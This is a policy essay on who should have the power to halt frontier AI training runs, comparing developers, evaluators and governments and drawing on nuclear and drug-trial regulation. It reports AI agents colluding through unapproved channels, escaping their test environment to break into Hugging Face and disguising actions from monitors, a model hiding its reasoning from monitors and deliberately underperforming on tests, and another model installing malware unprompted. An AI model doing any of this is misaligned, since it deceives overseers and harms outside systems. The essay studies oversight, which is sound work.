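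| Version of the test | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs halted | Share of alarms that are false | Developers' loss | Everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 38 | 81% | 43 | 138 |
| Middle | 2 | 19 | 70% | 29 | 219 |
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 29% | 27 | 502 |

Developers who count only their own losses would choose the lenient test, which misses half of the dangerous runs. Someone who counts everyone's losses would choose the strict test, even though four out of five of its alarms are false.

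Officials may have the opposite bias. If the public would blame a regulator for a disaster but not for a needless halt, the regulator's safest choice is to stop all 200 runs. That would lose 190 points, which is worse than using the strict test. Stopping every run would be much worse if delays did serious harm, for example by holding up new medicines. If each needless halt lost 10 points, the middle test would be best for everyone, with a loss of 390 points, compared with 1,900 for stopping every run.

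False alarms are less disruptive when pauses are short. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A second test could then determine whether the pause should become a long halt. If it cleared 90% of the safe runs and 10% of the dangerous ones, about 2 safe runs and 7 dangerous ones would remain stopped.

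Only about a fifth of the long halts would then be unnecessary. This estimate assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic because a harmless model that looks suspicious on the first test may also look suspicious on the second. The second test also would not catch the dangerous runs that the first one missed.

### What OpenAI noticed, and what it stopped

OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognize the problem before agents broke into Hugging Face. The first came in late May, when the internal team saw the message board in use. The second came on June 27, when, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a test of hacking skill and found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no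 need to stop the test.

Their decision may have looked sensible at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. But the agents had moved beyond the computers they were meant to attack, and the staff apparently had no rule that required a stop when this happened.

The third chance came on July 5, after the agents overloaded the store and caused an outage. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. They resumed the hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

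The day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's staff discovered that their own agents were involved only after another alert on July 19.

OpenAI did not stop all training of the model responsible, and of models derived from it, until July 25. That was six days after the July 19 alert and about two months after the internal team's first observation. OpenAI's accounts mention no earlier halt to that training. It had begun shutting down the hacking tests soon after the alert, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, though it found one more version still running on July 29.

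OpenAI trained the research model while agents had access to the message board and the internet, and it believes that training reinforced the habit of communicating through unapproved channels. If the company had halted training in late May and closed those channels, the model might not have learned to look for new ones in July.

OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has revised the software since the incident, knowing what to look for.

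Monitors who track only the overall rate of incidents can miss a rise in serious ones. In one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat while the rate of serious cases rose sharply.

### Models that are harder to monitor

These monitoring systems may be getting less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. The institute expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened.

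In December the institute reported what it had since found when testing frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute has seen the problem firsthand, since one of the recent incidents happened during its own testing.

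OpenAI has seen similar changes. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and sometimes shows less when it has information about a monitor. OpenAI also found cases where the model deliberately did badly on a test. The company says this does not mean Astra routinely deceives people. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor.

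Fewer warning signs could mean that the model behaves better or that it is harder to catch. If models became better at hiding and the invented test caught only 40% of dangerous runs instead of 80%, alarms would fall from 27 to 23, but missed dangerous runs would rise from two to six.

Another obstacle is the amount of material to review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the July message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the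 attempts the company observed affected the logs its monitors read.

The problem will probably grow as AI does more of the research. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from the UK institute to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The institute acknowledges that it is highly uncertain about the pace of change and that many of its figures come from the developers. It says of the current methods that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace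 human control, calls for global action*.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders see evidence during a training run. Amodei describes a team from an organization such as METR that would examine training processes as well as finished models, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to the state, while the first embedded evaluators work inside AI companies with the companies' permission.

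Mowshowitz notes that the companies have not yet given independent evaluators the full access they promised. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since repeated the call for these evaluators to have access to internal systems.

METR investigated the break-in before Amodei made his proposal, but the investigation shows what a company may accept and refuse. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts.

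OpenAI also set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR could therefore explain what the agents did in July, but it was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should have halted training in May, which was the most important issue for deciding who should stop a run.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Taking no fee gives it one less reason to please the company, but it still needs to be invited back. METR writes that it knew its report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

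OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR could say whether the removals mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, would have.

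According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants deeper investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is too slow for deciding whether to stop a run, but it would suit deciding whether to resume one.

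Amodei describes embedded evaluators who would report incidents, but he doesn't give them the power to stop anything or say who should receive their reports. The recipient matters because an evaluator who can tell only the company adds little to what its own staff already know. Auditors under the White House Accord have this limitation because they report to the company's board. Amodei's proposed law would also give the government the power to halt development. If the evaluators could call the regulator directly, the two measures would reinforce each other.

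### What government institutes can see

A regulator that received such a call would need staff who could understand it. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. It tests leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and passes the results to the developers.

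Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and invented fake identities, though nobody had told it to. The researchers halted the exercise after about an hour, but they had no power to stop Anthropic's training.

Developers also decide what the institute sees. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Officials could learn very late about models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

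The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has similar voluntary partnerships with developers but has been less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The US government's methods for evaluating models are also largely secret. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information and received 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests, but it also prevents independent scientists from finding out whether the tests are any good.

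The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has stronger rights. It can use the Commission's powers under the AI Act without an invitation, but it has to know what to ask for. The Commission received the companies' answers about their escaped agents four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
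|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Largest government team in the field, by its own account | Smaller team; lost its director in July 2026 | Smaller research team, but part of a regulator |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Legal powers, though their reach before release is disputed |
| Power to halt training | None | None of its own; its assessments can inform Commerce Department orders | Disputed |

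The British institute thus has the largest team but no right to demand access, while the AI Office has legal powers but fewer researchers to use them. According to Inc. Russia, the British institute plans to publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models and on openness about automated research. The standards will be voluntary, but they could bring officials earlier warnings from developers that follow them.

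## Who has the stronger claim to decide?

Even if everyone agreed on a test's results, someone would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Supporters of government control argue that the danger falls on people outside the company, who should have a say through their representatives. Supporters of developer control argue that officials know too little or would abuse the power to halt training.

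### People who never agreed to the risk

Someone who buys a car accepts some danger in return for using it, but the people a training run might harm may never use AI and may not know the run exists. Jacob Coxon's complaint that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is partly about consent, because the companies decide how much risk everyone else takes.

Neither a developer nor a government can ask each person, but a legislature can debate the risk in public, and voters can remove the government. This is why Alaga and Schuett, who proposed coordinated pausing, wanted the law to take over in the long run. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down.

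One reply is that governments represent only their own voters. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote on who regulates a training run in Texas. An American regulator could represent Americans better than a company's executives can, but it could not claim to represent everyone at risk.

Consent can also justify continuing a risky run. If a legislature hears the evidence and votes to let such runs go ahead, citizens who fear them have lost fairly. The consent argument therefore supports giving elected governments the decision, but it doesn't imply that they should halt any run.

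### A company that judges its own product

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he pointed to their data centers, expertise, and possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users. He called this an awkward thing for the head of an AI company to say.

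A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to believe the model is safe. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives need not have been dishonest, because when evidence is unclear, people who want to continue tend to find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

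Independent evaluators could correct some of this bias without handing the decision to the government. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposed framework for legislation, called for at least one such evaluator to publish a review of each frontier developer's tests and risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that evaluators would not be allowed financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. But the framework would also let the government block risky models, so Anthropic apparently does not think evaluators are enough.

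Governments have conflicts of interest too. The US government buys AI for its military and wants to stay ahead of China. In September, Trump wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (quoted in Business Today, *Don't kill the Golden Goose*). A regulator who answered directly to a president with that view might find it as hard to halt a run as the developer would. The objection to developers judging themselves therefore supports an independent agency more strongly than government control in general.

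### When the company bears only part of the harm

The economic argument for government control doesn't assume that anyone is biased. Let *p* be the probability that continuing a run causes a disaster, *H* the total harm from that disaster, and *C* the cost of delay. Society gains from a halt when

*p* × *H* > *C*

The company bears only a share of the harm, *s*. It gains from a halt when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

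As an invented example, suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the company would bear 5% of it, and a three-month halt would cost $10 billion.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a disaster | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected harm if the chance is 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the halt | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Better choice at a 1% chance | Halt | Continue |
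| Chance above which a halt is worthwhile | 0.1% | 2% |

If the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 2%, a company that considers only its own gains and losses will continue a run that it should stop for everyone else's sake, even if it estimates the risk perfectly.

Sacks has suggested that companies already bear much of the harm. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told companies calling for a slowdown that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. The threat of lawsuits does raise *s*, the company's share of the harm. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so once the damage exceeds that amount, the share it can cover shrinks as the damage grows. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning of "catastrophic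 or existential risks to humanity". At a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic could cover at most 2% of the losses from a $100 trillion disaster.

A better reply is that the company also bears only part of the cost of delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a halt could delay other cures. The Brookings commentary on the 2023 letter made a similar objection, citing drug development, education and access to legal services. If the halt in the example cost the company $10 billion but cost society $200 billion, society would gain only if the chance of disaster was above 2%. The company would then make the right decision for everyone even if it considered only its own interests. It is too willing to continue only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the cost of delay.

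When one run is halted briefly, the company probably bears a large share of the loss. The public can still use existing models and those of rivals, and much of the company's lost revenue goes to its competitors, so it isn't a loss to society. A halt of the whole industry for several years would be different, because everyone would wait longer for the benefits. The inequality therefore supports outside control of short halts of particular runs more strongly than it supports a government ban on all large runs.

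### Speed and knowledge

Developers have a practical advantage because their engineers understand the run and control the machines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei argues that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

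But officials can act quickly once they have the legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June when it forced two Anthropic models offline. The department may not have understood the risk well, though.

The lack of knowledge is harder to fix. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs well, and the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He has seen this in Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but changing a law is much harder. Lawfare similarly warns that the definitions of AI in many state and federal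 bills may not fit future models.

This is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a law, but a weaker objection to letting an expert agency judge each run on the evidence and update its tests as models change. Amodei himself has moved toward the second approach. Until 2026 he mainly supported rules that made companies disclose their safety work. In June he called for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. That proposal did not cover training, though his later ones do.

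### Regulators who serve the industry

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Sacks said that Amodei's September call for a slowdown looked like regulatory capture, because rules could protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Earlier that year, when Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

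Whether a rule protects the leading developers depends on who has to pay for it. If every developer had to spend $20 million on tests before training a model, that would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million run. Exempting smaller runs would remove most of the larger developers' advantage, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting companies that do not operate at the frontier. A power to halt only the largest runs would affect Anthropic and its main rivals, and smaller companies could catch up during a halt.

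Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Officials may depend on developers for information, or hope to work for them later, and so never order a halt. This seems the greater danger to public safety. But it is not a reason to leave the decision to developers, who would then not have to convince anyone else that a run was safe.

### Does permission weaken a company's sense of duty?

Sacks told the companies that he supported their decision to be responsible, "but stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," accusing them of using the government as an excuse. His remark also suggests a broader worry about licensing, that an engineer who sees a strange result in an approved run may assume the regulator already knew about it and judged it harmless. If the regulator is relying on the engineer to report such results, neither will act on it.

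The law can reduce this problem by treating approval as a minimum. Even after a regulator approves a run, the law could require the developer to stop if new evidence of danger appears, and could keep the developer open to lawsuits. Emergency powers create less of the problem, because a developer cannot point to official permission if officials never approve runs in advance.

### A government that can stop any run

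A government that can halt any training run can also use the threat of a halt to pressure developers. It could stop a critic's run and leave a supporter's alone, or demand that a company remove a safeguard that officials dislike. It could also halt private runs while continuing its own. Some opponents of a pause argue that enforcing one worldwide would take a global authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny. This objection is stronger against a worldwide ban than against a national power to halt a small number of very large runs.

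Amodei wants the government to have a blocking power but fears how the government could use it. He writes that AI may soon be too powerful to "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. His company has since become the best test of whether such checks work.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote one of those laws to deal with sabotage by hostile foreign actors, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026).

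Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. Within about a week, the Pentagon thus treated the company as both essential to national security and a threat to it.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and exceeded its authority. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The official assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned.

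On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the case about the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

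The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against all business with Anthropic. Although neither case was about training, the government was punishing a developer for being too cautious. Officials with the power to halt training might likewise use it against a company whose safeguards got in their way.

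The courts quickly gave Anthropic some protection. Lin first blocked the government's actions in March, within weeks of the dispute becoming public. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about similar conduct. Lin also relied heavily on public statements in which officials attacked the company for its "arrogance", and a judge would have less evidence if officials were more discreet.

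Narrow triggers could help. Amodei would limit the blocking power to four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Officials would need an outside assessment, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism. Under such a law, a dispute over contract terms could not justify an order. But the June export controls might still have been allowed, because officials said they were worried about hacking.

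A time limit would reduce the harm from a bad order. A law could, for example, let an official halt a run for 14 days and require a judge to approve anything longer. A company whose run was wrongly halted would then lose about two weeks. The law would also need to bar officials from reissuing the same order with a new date.

Courts might even restrict the government's power too much. The Brookings commentary suggests that developers have a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment protects training a model on lawfully obtained data. If judges accepted that argument, the government might struggle to stop a truly dangerous run.

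### Would a government use the power?

The Trump administration has shown little interest in halting training. After Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". He called the companies' concerns a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Vice President JD Vance was milder, telling Americans not to be afraid of AI but acknowledging that it had risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Traitors, Beware*.

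Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and boasted that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His claim to power looks exaggerated for training, since existing laws offer only doubtful ways to halt a run. But it fits his administration's record, which includes the June export order and the Pentagon's blacklisting. The administration seems willing to coerce a particular company but unwilling to slow the industry.

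The White House Accord left responsibility with the companies. Basu reports that Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the agreement only "a start". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, compared the dispute between a fearful industry and fearless governments to the one between Robert Oppenheimer and President Truman, and concluded that a slowdown would not happen.

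That conclusion may not hold for long, because politicians change their minds and lose elections. Two years after vetoing California's stronger bill, Governor Newsom told state officials to develop new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). A serious accident could change other politicians' minds faster.

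For now, a law that gave the decision to the president alone might result in no halts at all. An unwilling government is a strong reason to keep developers under their own duty to stop, but a weaker reason to deny the power to future governments, which may want to use it.

### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked Americans about trust and responsibility in AI, though not exactly who should halt a training run. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When asked what American companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down.

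Other polls found similar doubts about self-regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an Associated Press poll from around the same time, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

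Americans don't have much faith in the government either. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds doubted that federal policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue, and few thought either party would handle it better.

When pollsters offer both companies and the government as options, people tend to choose both. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54% of voters gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility and 51% gave it to the federal government, a difference within the margin of error. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and that more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

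An independent authority may be the most popular answer. Social Europe describes a survey in 11 countries in which majorities wanted such an authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The survey dates from spring 2024, so recent accidents did not influence it, but it asked about general oversight rather than stopping training.

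Public support for having a say over AI may not put much pressure on politicians. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a poll in which voters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. An organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll.

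### What each choice would mean

The four main ways of dividing responsibility have different side effects. These are judgments, since no country has tried the last two for training runs.

| Who decides | Accountability | Innovation | Market concentration | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Weak until harm occurs | Fewest delays | No new barriers, but the least careful company may gain ground | The company chooses what to reveal |
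| Developer under outside audit | Outsiders can expose a bad decision but not reverse it | Small delays | Audit fees weigh more on small companies | Evaluators see trade secrets; the public sees what they may publish |
| Government in emergencies | Officials answer to courts and voters for each order | Little effect until an order comes | Low, unless officials favor one company | Officials may classify their reasons |
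| Government approval in advance | The regulator shares the blame for a bad run | Every covered run may have to wait | High without exemptions for small runs | The regulator holds sensitive files on every frontier model |

Shared responsibility can make it harder to hold anyone accountable. If a licensed run caused a disaster, the company could blame the regulator for approving it, and the regulator could blame the company for the evidence it supplied. A written record of who saw which test results, and what they decided, would make those excuses easier to check. Responsibility for an emergency order is clearer because one official signs it, but there is no signature to identify who was responsible when officials fail to act.

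The effect on innovation depends on how many runs a rule covers and how long the regulator takes. A two-week review of the few largest runs each year would delay little, but a six-month review could leave a model out of date before its training began. Companies might also split their work into smaller runs to stay below the rule's threshold, which would slow them down without making anyone safer.

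Officials need to keep some details secret, since publishing the details of a dangerous ability could help people copy it. But when they keep all their reasons secret, neither the company nor the public can tell whether a halt is justified or political. The letter that took Fable 5 offline did not explain the security concern even to Anthropic. A law could require officials to give the developer and a judge their full evidence immediately, and to publish a summary after the danger had passed.

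## How do other hazardous fields divide the power to stop?

In nuclear power, drug testing and aviation, a regulator can order a company to stop, but the company is usually supposed to act first. Biologists have relied more on voluntary restraint and on the agencies that pay for their research.

| | Detect danger | Decide to stop | Carry out the stop | Decide to resume | Answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
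| Nuclear power | Plant operator; government inspectors on site | Operator; regulator if the operator fails to | Operator | Regulator, after a serious breach | Operator, sometimes including individual staff |
| Drug trials | Company, trial doctors and an outside committee | Company, often on the committee's advice; regulator | Company and trial doctors | Regulator, if it ordered the stop | Company |
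| Aviation | Manufacturer, airlines and accident investigators | Airlines; each country's regulator | Airlines | Each country's regulator | Manufacturer and airlines |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Scientists | Scientists | Each laboratory | A scientific conference | Nobody in particular |
| Research on enhanced viruses, 2014–17 | Scientists and officials | White House | Funding agencies and laboratories | US health department | Laboratories that took the money |

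### Reactors with limits in the license

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and each license sets limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations, automatic equipment should correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. If the reactor exceeds the limit anyway, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC and find the cause, and cannot restart it without the NRC's permission. For a lesser fault, such as a broken backup pump, the operator must shut down the reactor or use another remedy that the license allows until it has fixed the fault.

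The operator doesn't have to weigh lost revenue against danger, because the company and the NRC settled that question when they wrote the license. But someone still has to watch the instruments. On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that control room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says investigators found within a week that the sleeping and inattention had gone on for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. On March 31 the NRC ordered the one reactor then running to shut down within 36 hours.

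The NRC issued the order because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). It did not need a dangerous reading to justify the order. An AI regulator could use a similar test, showing that a developer was failing to respond to alarms or could not stop a run promptly when it tried, without having to prove that a model was dangerous.

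After operators slept on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sought to hold both the company and its staff responsible. *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* (Los Angeles Times) reports that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once all dozed at the same time. The company's fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) also proposed action against the individual members of the shift staff.

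The NRC was much less decisive at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. After cracked tubes turned up in the lid of another plant's reactor vessel, the NRC asked the operators of similar plants to inspect theirs by December 31, 2001, or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait until its planned refueling at the end of March. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the NRC drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February.

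After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six-inch-thick steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

GAO found that the NRC had no written guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance for license changes instead. The NRC underestimated the risk, and even its own estimate was above the level it generally accepted. Inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse saw acid deposits on the lid but did not realize what they meant. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could make the same mistakes, especially if the company had a reputation for caution.

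Reactor operators should obviously be awake, but the shutdown decision at Davis-Besse depended on a disputed estimate of probability. Arguments about halting training runs will usually be more like the one over Davis-Besse. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

Reactors are also easier to judge than training runs. Engineers know which quantities to measure and many of the ways a reactor can fail, and a plant may run for decades with much the same design. No measurement of a model is as informative as the temperature of a reactor core, and developers start a large run to create abilities that earlier models lacked. Competition between nuclear plants is also weaker. When one shuts down, others supply the electricity without getting closer to building a more dangerous reactor.

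### Drug trials, where missing evidence can justify a stop

A company that tests a new drug on people must watch for harm as the results come in. Under eCFR's *§ 312.56 Review of ongoing investigations*, if the company determines that the drug presents an "unreasonable and significant risk", it must end the trials that carry the risk as soon as possible, and at most five working days after deciding that they should stop. It must also tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the ethics boards and the doctors involved. But the five days start only when the company makes that decision, so a company that is slow to admit the danger can keep the trial going.

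Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results at intervals. While the trial is running, the committee is often the only group that can compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) traces the idea to a 1967 report by government advisers, who recognized that people closely involved in a trial might not be fully objective about its early results.

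A clinical trial's data monitoring committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the company running it decides. The committee is not completely independent, because the company usually chooses and pays its members. FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious harm. FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research in which not every patient consents.

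This advisory arrangement can still work quickly. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial the day it heard the committee's advice to stop, although it had spent about $800 million on the drug. It could have rejected the advice, but it would have struggled to defend that decision if more patients had died.

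Committees must also guard against false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a committee checks the accumulating results five times, each time accepting a 5% chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. The chance of at least one mistake is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set a stricter standard before the trial begins. Developers who test many checkpoints during a training run have a similar problem. Setting the threshold in advance would limit false alarms and make it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result.

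The FDA can step in with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists five grounds for holding a trial in the first phase of human testing:

- Patients would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running the trial are not qualified.
- The information given to those doctors is misleading, wrong or incomplete.
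- The company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.
- A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring, with some exceptions.

In later phases, the FDA can also hold a trial whose plan clearly cannot meet its stated aims. The main time limits are short:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| FDA reviews a new application to test a drug | 30 days, after which testing may begin unless the FDA objects |
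| FDA imposes a hold | No waiting period; it can do so by telephone |
| FDA explains the hold in writing | 30 days after imposing it |
| FDA answers the company's complete response | 30 days after receiving it |
| Every trial of the drug remains on hold | After a year, the FDA may make the application inactive |

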